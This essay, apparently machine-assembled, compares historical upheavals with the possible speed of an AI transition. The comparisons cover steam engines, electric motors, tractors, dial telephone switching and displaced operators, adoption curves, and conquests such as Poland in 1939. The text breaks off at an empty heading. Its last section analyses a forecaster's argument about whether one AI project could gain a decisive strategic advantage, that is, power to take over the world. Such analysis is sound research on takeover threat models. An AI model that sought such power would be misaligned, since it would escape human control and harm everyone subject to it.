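# Invasions, migrations and gold rushes as analogies for the speed of an AI transition

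## How do past upheavals enter arguments about the speed of AI?

Take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) would go from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and effect. Writers on AI disagree about how long it would last, and they draw much of their evidence from history. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and about a century passed before engines moved ships and trains. Other upheavals were faster. The German conquest of Poland in 1939 took weeks, and the California gold rush took a few years. People who expect a slow take-off, lasting decades, tend to cite machines, while those who expect a fast one, lasting months or a few years, tend to cite invasions, migrations and settlement.

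*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes "timelines", how long until advanced AI exists, from "takeoff speed", how quickly things change after that. A learner driver who took ten years to pass the test and then won a professional race within a month would have had a late start but a fast takeoff.

In October 2024, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, published *Big tech transitions are slow* in his newsletter, Roots of Progress. He argued that engines and electric motors took decades or centuries to make older methods obsolete, because early models were poor and owners had to redesign whole factories around them. He granted that the great transitions have been getting faster, since agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and he guessed that AI would take decades.

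One reader answered that the estimate depends on what a forecaster compares AI to. A new technology takes decades to work its way into an economy. An educated, enterprising immigrant who already knows the local customs might do it in years, months or even weeks, because they look for openings without waiting for instructions. The reader added that no AI of this kind existed in 2024, and that building one would probably take a new type of learning algorithm.

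Another reader went further, arguing that settlers could arrive in a gold-rush town overnight and begin to replace the people who already lived there, without those people first growing gradually richer until they caught up. He also gave a small example of his own. He wanted decorated initial letters for his website, but commissioning artists looked likely to cost thousands of dollars and take months. When image generators became good enough, he dropped the search that same night and never resumed it.

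### Tools and replacements

The gold-rush reply rests on the distinction in economics between complements and substitutes. A complement makes a worker or an organisation more productive, so its effect depends on their learning to use it. A baker who buys a mixer, for example, sells more bread once he has worked out which doughs it suits. A substitute does the work in their place, as when factory bread takes the baker's customers whether or not he changes how he bakes. On this view, an illustrator may spend years mastering each new feature of her editing software, and nobody can make her learn faster, but her client can replace her within minutes of an upgrade to an image generator.

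Complements spread by diffusion, as people and organisations choose to use them. Contactless payment, for example, diffused as shops bought card readers and customers got used to tapping. According to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma*, the sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the idea in 1962, and tractors took more than seventy years to diffuse even though they were a sensible purchase. Displacement, by contrast, happens when an existing group, method or institution loses work, land or power. A corner shop that closes a year after a superstore opens nearby has been displaced, even though its owner adopted nothing new.

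The story of the initial letters supports less than it seems to, because it concerns one customer making a low-stakes purchase, with no company records to connect and no regulator to satisfy. Someone still had to adopt the technology. The artist didn't have to learn anything, but the client had to try the generator and like the result. Some of the letters, a set of ten for a Halloween theme, displaced nobody, because the client would never have commissioned them from a person. Substitution can be instant in a single transaction, but across an economy it depends on how fast clients and employers switch, which the anecdote doesn't measure.

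A machine can also be a complement and a substitute at the same time. Railways replaced horses for long-distance haulage but gave them more to carry to and from the stations, so the number of horses rose at first, as Roots of Progress recounts.

### From a past case to a forecast

The reader who proposed the immigrant analogy was disputing a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. A homeowner, for example, might estimate how long her new kitchen will take by asking the neighbours about theirs. She will expect the same job to take two weeks if she classes it as redecorating, but months if she classes it as building work.

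Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, argued for a similar change of reference class in 2025, in the discussion of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. Economists already hold that when a human population grows by birth or immigration, demand and production rise, and goods get cheaper as producers gain experience. Byrnes suggested keeping this account but replacing "humans" with "AGIs" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities).

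A reference class gathers many cases. An analogy usually leans on one, and the inference then has four steps. It starts from a source case, the past episode. It picks out a feature that the episode supposedly shares with the target case, here the arrival of advanced AI. It names a cause that linked the feature to the speed of events. Then it draws a conclusion about how fast AI will go. The comparisons of 2024 look like this when the steps are written out:

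| Source case | Feature it supposedly shares with AI | Cause of the speed | Conclusion for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam engines and electric motors | A widely useful machine with poor early models | Users waited for better models and then had to redesign their workplaces | Decades |
| An educated immigrant | Learns and acts without detailed direction | The newcomer does the adapting, so the workplace has little to change | Weeks to years |
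| Settlers in a gold-rush town | Does the work without the residents' help | The newcomers set up their own town and did not wait for the existing society to develop | Almost immediate, once it starts |

People who argue from history mostly state the first two columns and the last, but the argument depends on the third. Suppose the neighbour's kitchen took six months because the stone came from Italy by sea. The homeowner is buying tiles for her own kitchen from a shop in town, so she can't use the neighbour's six months to estimate how long hers will take. It may still take that long if the plumber is busy, but she needs a different reason to think so.

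The same check applies to every row of the table. Electric motors were slow to change factories partly because the old buildings ran their machines from one central shaft. An AI that reads the same messages and fills in the same forms as a clerk needs no new building, so if the buildings were the cause, the fifty years that motors took are not a guide to AI unless offices turn out to need a redesign too. A commenter on Roots of Progress thought they would, because buyers want an AI module that they can plug in where the old system was, then find that training, career paths and eventually the structure of the industry have to change too. The settlers' speed depended on not needing the residents' agreement, whereas a company selling AI to a hospital needs a contract, access to patient records and usually somebody's permission. Where all of that applies, the speed of a gold rush doesn't indicate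 how quickly a hospital will adopt AI, however good the AI is.

For the immigrant the cause is self-direction, and several people in the 2024 discussion thought it would hold for AI. Humans did the work of fitting every earlier technology into the economy. A sufficiently independent AI could do that work itself. One participant treated the job as a quantity of skilled engineering hours, which makes the argument easy to write down. If an integration needs *H* hours, and *N* workers each supply *h* hours a year, it takes

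*T* = *H* / (*N* × *h*) years.

A hypothetical job of 100,000 hours would take ten engineers five years if each worked 2,000 hours a year. If AI supplied the equivalent of a thousand engineers, the job would take about eighteen days. But this calculation assumes that the work can be split among that many engineers and that nothing has to wait. If the job also needed a regulator's approval, which took two years regardless of the number of engineers, the total would fall from seven years to a little over two.

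In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander also weighs fast adoption against regulation. He says companies were slow to adopt computers because they had to hire technical staff and buy specialist software. An AGI could do that work itself, so a firm might sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next. He calls regulation a very strong argument for delay, but adds that it set back even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

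Citing a past episode does not settle which of its features matter. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) also brings up the California gold rush, but does not compare its speed with AI's. It says the race to build AI products is not the same thing, but carries a similar danger that huge profits will distort people's values. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent for AI, cautioned that his set of examples "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive" (Kokotajlo, 2020).

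### When the clock starts

Sudden events usually have a long run-up. Preparation time is the years of build-up before the event that an analogy cites. Displacement time runs from first contact until the existing group has lost most of its position. A supermarket chain may spend four years buying land, getting planning permission and building a store, then take most of a corner shop's customers within six months. Germany spent years rearming before its army defeated Poland in about five weeks.

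An analogy that includes only the displacement time makes the whole change look as short as its last stage. The six months show how little time the shopkeeper had once the supermarket opened, which is a good reason to prepare early. But they don't help predict when the next supermarket will open in a town where nobody has yet bought the land, and they leave out the four years in which the shopkeeper could have read the planning notices.

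Much of the disagreement of 2024 comes from measuring from different starting points. Crawford counted from Newcomen's engine, which was useful for little except pumping water out of mines, so his figure includes a great deal of preparation. The gold-rush reply counted only from the arrival of the wagons. Both figures could be right about AI if a long preparation ends in a brief displacement.

It is also unclear where AI stands on Crawford's clock. One reader pointed out that nobody has said which invention corresponds to the steam engine. It could be ChatGPT, the transformer (the 2017 network design on which modern chatbots rest), or the digital computer. Another reader noted that in 2024 the world might have been seven years into a change lasting two decades, or twenty years into one lasting five decades. The first change would end in 2037 and the second in 2054, and "decades" fairly describes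 either.

### What "fast" measures

AI's abilities and use can each grow fast, and people can lose their position fast, but none of these guarantees the others. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the sharp differences among job forecasts to several separate uncertainties, including how fast capabilities improve, how fast AI spreads and how far it can replace human labour.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how fast AI's abilities alone would grow. Alexander explained Davidson's model on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. In the model, AI helps with AI research, which produces better AI, which helps more. Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. "Can" meant only that the AI would be clever enough. It would still need a robot body to mend a pipe, and companies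 would have to adapt it to particular tasks.

In his later essay Alexander estimates the steps separately. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. He also gives even odds that AI will be plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI. By these estimates, AI would probably surpass the best humans before it was doing half of those jobs. Alexander presents the figures as his own judgements, but they show that a forecast can predict both fast progress in ability and slow adoption without contradiction.

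Some researchers deny that AI's abilities can get so far ahead of its use. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that each round of progress in AI has to wait until the previous round is in wide use, because developers learn things from deployment that they cannot learn in the laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes this argument and a possible reply, which is that skills such as writing computer code may need little outside feedback, and an AI that became superb at them might pick up general abilities on the way. Slow diffusion would hold back further progress if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but it may matter less if the reply is right.

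Loss of position is harder to infer from either. Use can grow quickly without anyone losing anything, as when accountants adopt a better spreadsheet. Alexander's diffusion gap doesn't isolate this loss, since a growing firm can give AI half of its work without dismissing anyone. "Slow" is also relative. One of Crawford's readers accepted his timescale of decades for the sake of argument, and observed that human work would then lose almost all its economic value by the time a newborn niece finished graduate school.

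For people whose work, land or power is at stake, whether engines or settlers are the better analogy depends on whether the new thing can displace them without their adopting it. If they have to adopt it first, they can't be displaced faster than they learn to use it. Otherwise, the speed depends on who does adopt it and what obstacles those adopters face.

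## How long have new machines taken to displace old methods?

People who expect a slow AI transition rely on the examples of the steam engine, the electric motor, the farm tractor and the automatic telephone exchange. Each took at least forty years to take over most of the work that people, animals or older machines had done. The causes of delay differed considerably between machines.

### Engines, tractors and horses

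Newcomen's engine of 1712 moved a beam up and down, which suited a pump but could not turn a millstone or drive a saw. For a long time, the best way to power a factory with steam was to have the engine pump water uphill and then run the water over an ordinary water wheel. The engine also burned so much coal that it paid only where coal was very cheap, usually at a coal mine. Factories began to use steam widely more than fifty years after Newcomen's engine, once James Watt and other inventors had produced engines that used much less fuel and turned a wheel smoothly. Transport took longer still, because even Watt's engines were too heavy to move themselves. Builders needed high-pressure steam to make them smaller, and steamships and locomotives appeared only in the early 1800s.

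Even in 1830, Britain had only about 160,000 horsepower in use, the power of about 1,000 typical modern cars, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). The country's mix of jobs barely changed until the 1850s.

Horses took the longest to displace. The railways brought them extra work, and the American agricultural census of 1860 remarked on how fast their numbers were still rising. Steam engines never became light enough to do most farm work without damaging the soil, so farmers had to wait for the internal combustion engine. The first recognisably modern tractors date from the start of the twentieth century. American farms still had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, and about 3 million by 1960.

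Early tractors could pull a plough, but most could not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, so farmers who bought one still had to keep horses. In 1924 International Harvester began selling the Farmall, which could do both jobs. Cost also mattered. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) models American farming from 1910 to 1960, with farmers switching as soon as it pays. The model reproduces the slow spread of tractors without assuming that farmers were ignorant or reluctant, because tractors improved gradually and farm wages stayed low for years. If the model is right, the delay came from the machine and the price of labour, and a tractor that had improved as much in three years as the real one did in thirty would have spread much sooner.

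The slow change also helped farm workers find other work. Erik Hurst, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that they could move into manufacturing because the skill gap was small and the timing was right, according to Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*. He contrasts them with about 2 million American men who dropped out of the workforce as manufacturing shrank over the past 25 years, when no neighbouring industry could employ them.

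### The factory around the motor

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the capacity that drove factory machines, and steam engines supplied around 80%. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, puts the motors' share at 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

The layout of steam-powered factories helps explain why this took so long. One large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every machine had to stand in a row parallel to a shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

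Factory owners first used electricity to replace only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old kind of shafts and belts. Other owners then divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own short shaft and motor. Finally, owners put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

Manufacturers had little reason to hurry the switch from steam to electric motors. Using one motor to drive a group of machines typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of the product, so the saving came to less than 1% of costs. Giving every machine its own motor cost more to install, because each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load. Together, these motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the whole group.

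The large gain came from the layout. Without shafts overhead, a manager could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes above them. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. But to get that gain, an owner had to rearrange the factory, and in many cases build a new one.

The economic historian Paul David (1990) tried to explain why computers, by then common in American offices, had done so little for productivity. He pointed out that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, and electricity took roughly two more decades to reach the halfway mark in homes and factories. David attributed the delay largely to the old factories, which still worked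 well enough that replacing them was rarely profitable.

Productivity figures fit his account. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. But Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, also points to a change besides electricity, the rise of large companies whose salaried managers coordinated the flow of materials. In the early 1920s Ford, for instance, cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

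In *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier and longer version of his paper, David cautioned that the comparison with electricity has many limits if taken literally. Where the comparison holds, a firm that gives an AI one clerk's tasks and changes nothing else resembles the mill at Taftville. It can make that change quickly, but most of the benefit may not come until it reorganizes its work.

### Ninety years to replace one task

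The automatic telephone exchange is a better test than the motor of the idea that substitutes spread fast, because it replaced people, while the motor mostly replaced another machine. Operators in manual exchanges connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With an automatic exchange, the caller turned a dial and the equipment made the connection.

Automatic telephone switching was invented in 1889. AT&T, the company that ran most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32% of its total by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978.

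In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why AT&T took so long to automate what looks like one simple task, connecting telephone calls. AT&T had plenty of capital, experienced managers and its own equipment factory, so a lack of money or know-how can't explain the delay. For years the automatic equipment was no better or cheaper than operators. The company had also arranged nearly everything else around the operators, including its billing, prices, accounts and equipment, and had to adapt all of this before automation could pay.

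After that slow start, the size of towns had more to do with how long AT&T took to finish automating its switchboards. A network of *N* telephones has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections between pairs, which is 4,950 for a village with 100 telephones and about 50 million for a town with 10,000. Operators could handle the village easily. In a big city their work grew so complicated that the switchboards held up the whole service, so AT&T automated the big cities first and reached small places as the equipment improved and the towns grew. The Depression slowed the work, and a wartime copper shortage stopped it for several years.

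Some inventions avoid these delays because little around them has to change. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of hybrid maize, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions because they could keep farming much as before. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without much change in how doctors practised. So whether a technology replaces someone is a poor guide to how fast it spreads unless we also consider how many other things depend on the task it takes over.

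### What happened to the operators

The change was gradual nationally but abrupt in each town, because towns switched at different times. The telephone company spent two or three years getting approval, installing equipment, handing out dial telephones and printing new directories. Then, in a few minutes, its engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new machinery. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939, so its operators kept their switchboards fourteen years longer.

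Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied American towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, where everyone usually switched to dial telephones at once. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80% immediately after the switch. The job had employed about 2% of working women of that age at any one time. Many more had held it at some point, because up to 40% of operators left each year.

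Tracing the women who lost their jobs was harder, because most changed their surnames when they married. The researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to follow more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared these women with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods, and compared towns that had switched with towns that had not.

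Ten years later, an operator from a town that had switched was about 8 percentage points less likely to be working as an operator. Most operators would have left the job by then anyway, so this drop amounts to about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. Women over 25 suffered most and were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Operators who still had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

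A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after the switch, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other towns. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and factories or on private switchboards. The other 27 had done neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

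Younger women fared much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in employment among those who reached working age after the switch. They became secretaries, typists and waitresses instead, and much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The limited wage data show no sign that pay fell. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and places the Depression had hit hard.

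AT&T's slowness probably helped. Nationally, the number of telephone industry operators rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, even as the company moved nearly a third of its telephones to dial. As with horses and railways, the expanding network created work for the old method while the new one was replacing it. Some displaced operators found jobs at exchanges in other towns, which they couldn't have done if every exchange had switched in the same month. The study therefore shows that local economies can absorb the sudden loss of one occupation, but not how they would cope with losing many occupations everywhere at once.

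### The arithmetic of an S-curve

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched letter S:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *t* is the date, *t*₀ is the date when half of the possible users have adopted, and *r* sets the speed. The curve follows from assuming that people take up a technology when they meet someone who already has it, so the share of users grows in proportion to users multiplied by non-users. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few non-users remain.

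Rearranging the formula gives the date at which any particular share *s* is reached:

*t* = *t*₀ + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *r*.

For a share of 90% the logarithm is ln 9, or 2.197, and for 10% it is −2.197. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 4.39/*r* years, so *r* is 0.146 a year for a spread that takes thirty years and 1.46 a year for one that takes three.

Two points on a curve are enough to estimate *r*. The table uses 5% in 1899 and 78% in 1929 for factory motors, and 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940 for dial telephones. Its last row is hypothetical.

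| Technology | *r* per year | Time from 10% to 90% | Early doubling time | Largest gain in one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric motors in American factories | 0.14 | 31 years | 5 years | 3.5 percentage points |
| Dial telephones at AT&T | 0.12 | 38 years | 6 years | 3 percentage points |
| A three-year spread | 1.46 | 3 years | Under 6 months | 35 percentage points |

A three-year spread would mean more than a third of all users switching in a single year. Neither historical case came close to that rate nationally, although the people of Lawrence all switched in one night.

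The curve also shows why it is hard to predict early on how long a transition will take. Growing from a 1% share to 10% takes 2.4/*r* years, which is about sixteen years on the thirty-year curve and a year and eight months on the three-year one. At 1%, an observer can tell the two technologies apart only by their growth rates, which can change if the machine improves or a war cuts off the copper supply.

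Real adoption doesn't have to follow the formula either. Extended back to 1919, the telephone curve gives a share of about 12%, but AT&T had only just installed its first dial telephones that year. The company's managers decided when each town would switch, so subscribers had no chance to copy their neighbours. For changes of this kind, a curve based on imitation may describe the totals reasonably well even though imitation isn't the cause.

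### Countries and whole economies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The estimated average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

That is decent evidence that new technologies now arrive sooner. Part of the shortening may be an artifact of the data, which end in 2000 and so can't show a forty-year lag for something invented in 1980. A technology can also arrive sooner without displacing the old method sooner. A country counts as adopting the tractor when its first farmers buy one, however many horses are still at work. In later research with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that adoption lags in poor countries had moved closer to those in rich ones, but the gap in how widely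 people used the technologies had grown.

Economic growth rates provide a much broader argument that new machines displace old methods slowly. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, a 2012 paper by the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon, traces output per person since 1300 in whichever country led the world economy, taking Britain until 1906 and the United States afterwards. The Economist cites his finding that growth in the leading country never exceeded about 2.5% a year, a rate at which incomes take 28 years to double. Poorer countries have grown faster, but by adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. The magazine infers that new technology has never destroyed jobs quickly enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long.

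The ceiling applies to averages over long periods. American output per person grew much faster than 2.5% in some years, including several during the Second World War. Also, Gordon was asking whether growth might fade away, and his figures don't measure how quickly people lost their jobs.

Growth and job loss are only loosely connected. According to The Economist, the share of American employment that moved between industries or occupations in the middle of the twentieth century was at times more than twice what it is today, and many people remember those years fondly. A town's operators could lose their jobs in a few minutes without any visible effect on national output. Still, if output per person in the United States grew faster than the ceiling of 2.5% a year while wages stagnated and profits jumped, The Economist would take it as an early sign that AI was breaking the historical pattern.

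### Ten times faster each time

Crawford accepted that the great transitions have been speeding up, and one of his readers estimated that each was about ten times as fast as the one before. Agriculture took a couple of thousand years and industry took a couple of centuries. If the pattern held, the next transition would take two decades and the one after that only a few years.

The pattern rests on only two completed transitions, which give two durations and one ratio between them. The forecaster is trying to predict the third duration, AI's. Robin Hanson's longer series of growth modes, which begins before farming, adds only a few more data points.

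Small changes in the dates also make a large difference. If agriculture took *A* years and industry took *I* years, the speed-up was *A*/*I*, and the same speed-up again would make the next transition last

*I* / (*A*/*I*) = *I*²/*A* years.

If the agricultural transition took 2,000 years and the industrial transition took 200, the same ratio gives 20 years for AI. But someone could reasonably end the industrial transition in 1830, when Britain had steamships and railways, or in about 2010, when much of Asia had industrialised. Counting from 1712, the first date gives roughly 120 years for industry and, by the same theory, 7 for AI. The second gives roughly 300 years for industry and 45 for AI.

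Individual machines don't show a steady tenfold speed-up either. Electric motors took about 45 years to go from their first use in a factory to supplying 78% of the power that drove factory machines. Dial telephones came later and took longer. Nearly 59 years passed between the first installation, in Norfolk, and the switch to dial at the last exchange, on Santa Catalina.

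## Why were some conquests so quick, and what do they show?

People who expect a fast AI take-off find conquest a better comparison than machinery because conquest does not require the conquered to buy anything or learn to use it. Germany destroyed the Polish state in five weeks in 1939, whereas AT&T spent two or three years preparing a single town for dial telephones.

### Five weeks in Poland

Germany attacked at dawn on 1 September 1939 with about 1.5 million soldiers, more than 2,500 tanks and about 2,000 aircraft. Poland had close to a million soldiers, several hundred armoured vehicles (mostly tiny two-man ones with a machine gun) and about 400 aircraft in its combat units. German troops came from three sides, because Germany also held East Prussia to the north and could use Slovakia to the south. Many Polish units were not in position because the government had put off full mobilisation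 at the urging of Britain and France, who still hoped to negotiate.

Britain and France declared war on 3 September but did little to draw German troops away. On 17 September the Soviet Union invaded Poland from the east with more than half a million soldiers, which ended any hope of holding out in the south-east. Warsaw surrendered on 28 September and the last large Polish force on 6 October.

Germany had been preparing for more than six years. The peace treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks. Hitler began to rearm soon after he took power in January 1933, brought back conscription in 1935, and could mobilise several million men by 1939. He also needed to know that the Soviet Union would not fight him over Poland. The two governments signed a pact on 23 August 1939, nine days before the invasion, with a secret protocol that divided Poland between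 them. Germany spent nearly seventy weeks preparing for each week of the campaign, counting from Hitler's first month in office.

Anyone could see the rearmament, but the secret protocol was much harder to foresee. A careful forecaster in 1938 might have predicted a war over Poland without knowing whether the Poles would fight on one front or two.

Only about 15 of the roughly 60 German divisions in Poland were armoured or motorised, although Time magazine's name for the campaign that same September, Blitzkrieg or "lightning war", suggests an army of tanks and lorries. In the other divisions, the infantry walked and horses pulled most of the guns and supply wagons. An infantry division needed 4,000 to 6,000 horses, and the army as a whole began the war with about half a million. Even the armoured divisions relied largely on light tanks, many of which carried nothing heavier than machine guns.

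The Polish cavalry has the opposite reputation because of a false story that its horsemen charged German tanks with lances and swords. The story comes from a skirmish near Krojanty on 1 September, the first day of the war. A Polish cavalry regiment surprised a battalion of German infantry in a clearing and scattered it with a sabre charge. German armoured vehicles then opened fire with machine guns, killing the Polish commander and about twenty of his men. Journalists who visited the field afterwards saw dead horses and German tanks, which had arrived after the fighting, and concluded that the cavalry had charged the tanks. Polish cavalry normally rode to the battlefield and fought on foot. At Mokra, on the same day, a cavalry brigade with anti-tank guns held up a German armoured division for most of the day.

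The German and Polish armies both depended on horses, but the Germans had gathered their tanks and lorries into a few divisions. These broke through and cut off Polish units before they could retreat, while the infantry marched behind. Only about a quarter of the attacking divisions had engines in place of horses when Poland fell. Electric motors had a similar share of American factory power in 1909, but factory owners who preferred steam could keep it, while Polish generals could not preserve their old methods by declining to convert.

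A state can fall long before the attacker's technology has spread through the attacker's own army. The German army, for example, never finished replacing its horses. If AI gave one government or company a similar advantage, the share of offices using AI might be a poor warning sign, because that government or company would need AI only in the few places that decided the outcome. The Polish case is weaker evidence about what happens after a conquest, because the Polish government carried on in exile, a large resistance movement formed, and Germany had lost the whole country by 1945.

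### Radios and signal flags

Military writers have compared AI with the German attack on France in May 1940, which forced an armistice in six weeks. No one appears to have used the Polish campaign as a model in published arguments about the speed of AI. Poland could have lost simply because it had fewer men and machines than Germany, but France's defeat can't be explained so easily.

1914-1918-online's *Military Lessons of the First World War* describes German officers who used their own initiative, leading tanks and motorised infantry with air support. The French and British had deployed for another static war. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, attributes the difference to how fast each side made decisions. The French had more tanks than the Germans, and most were better armed. But the Germans put radios in every vehicle they could, while most French tank commanders had to use signal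 flags. Breaking Defense reports that strategists in the United States, Russia and China increasingly think AI will provide the same kind of advantage.

The comparison is partly reasonable, because AI can shorten some decisions. But the radios helped so much because German officers also had permission to act on what they heard, and had recently practised doing so in Poland. If a commander gets a plan from an AI adviser in ten seconds and then waits six hours for headquarters to approve it, a faster adviser will save him at most ten seconds.

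### Wars that were supposed to be short

Less than two months after the Polish campaign, the Soviet Union attacked Finland. Soviet leaders expected to win within weeks, and on the second day they announced a communist government for Finland. Finland had about thirty tanks and the Soviet Union sent more than two thousand, a far greater advantage than Germany had over Poland. But Soviet columns had to keep to the few roads through the snow-covered forest, where Finnish ski troops split them into isolated groups. The war lasted 105 days and killed well over 100,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory but stayed independent.

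In June 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union with more than three million soldiers, and its planners expected to destroy the main Soviet armies before winter. The first months resembled the invasion of Poland on a larger scale, and by the end of the year the Germans had taken about three million prisoners. But the Soviet government had room to retreat. It moved more than 1,500 factories east and raised new armies. German trains couldn't run on the wider Soviet tracks until engineers had converted them, and the invading army had brought more than 600,000 horses, which needed feeding. In December the Germans were close to Moscow but short of fuel and winter clothing, and the Red Army drove them back.

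When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western officials also thought Kyiv could fall within days. Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel, an airport just outside the city, but could not secure it well enough to fly in reinforcements. A long armoured column heading for the capital stalled with too little fuel and food. The Ukrainian government stayed in Kyiv, and foreign governments sent weapons. Russia withdrew from the area around the capital within six weeks, and the war was still going on three years later.

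Better equipment alone does not explain why some conquests were quick. Finland was at a greater disadvantage in equipment than Poland, but it held out longer. Poland had enemies on every important side, an ally that did not reach it and, after 17 September, nowhere to retreat to. Finland was helped by its winter and forests, the Soviet Union by its size, and Ukraine by supplies from abroad. All three governments also survived the initial attack and kept giving orders.

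The people who planned these wars badly misjudged how long they would last, even though they could count their enemy's tanks and read his newspapers. A forecaster who expects AI to overwhelm its human rivals in weeks has much less information, and the quick conquest of Poland is not enough on its own to justify confidence in that forecast.

### The army of 1939 in the Europe of 1910

The German army of 1939 does appear in the literature on AI, but in a different war. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) asked whether a single AI project could gain the power to take over the world even if many projects were progressing in parallel. An advantage that large is called a "decisive strategic advantage", whether or not anyone uses it.

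To compare armies, he borrowed the Elo rating from chess, which turns the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. For a player who is *D* points ahead, the formula is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

if we ignore draws. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany stood about 400 points above Poland in 1939, and that in 1941 Germany and its allies stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which works out at a 15% chance of winning.

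He then imagined all of Germany in 1939 travelling back to 1910, where he thought it would again lead by about 400 points, this time over the whole world. If so, thirty years of progress in the industrial age was enough for a decisive advantage. He borrowed the AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. At that pace, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and leads of that length between technology companies are fairly common.

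A reader objected that the German tanks would run out of fuel. In 1939 Germany had limited reserves of fuel and ammunition and relied on trade, including goods from the Soviet Union that the Russia of 1910 could not have supplied. The factories and refineries of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality either. Drawing on Martin van Creveld's history of military supply, the reader added that earlier European armies had lived off the land and used captured equipment. But by the First World War, guns and railways differed so much between countries that an army could no longer count on using what it seized.

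Kokotajlo answered that Germany would either conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganise its industry within a year or two and then conquer the world. When the reader stood by the point about fuel, Kokotajlo accepted that he might be wrong.

The objection also exposes a weakness in using chess ratings for armies, which depend on supplies in a way that chess players don't. A tank division moved to 1910 would lose its refineries, spare parts and railways unless the whole country moved with it, and even then it would lose its foreign suppliers. The reader's other example was Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons in 2001 were left over from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States had far better equipment and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it meant for AI.

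He later withdrew a different part of his argument, after finding a mistake in how he had measured a lead. Suppose a company has 300 useful ideas that it has kept secret, and the field as a whole produces 100 ideas a year. Its rivals need

300 / 100 = 3 years

to catch up. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, the field produces 1,000 ideas a year and the same secrets are worth less than four months. The company would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. It may find them, since its own researchers have also sped up, but not if it gets most of its ideas from published work that its rivals can read too. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty during the twentieth century. He still thought that a thirty-year lead had been enough in the industrial age, and that a shorter one would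 be enough if progress sped up.

### Three small armies

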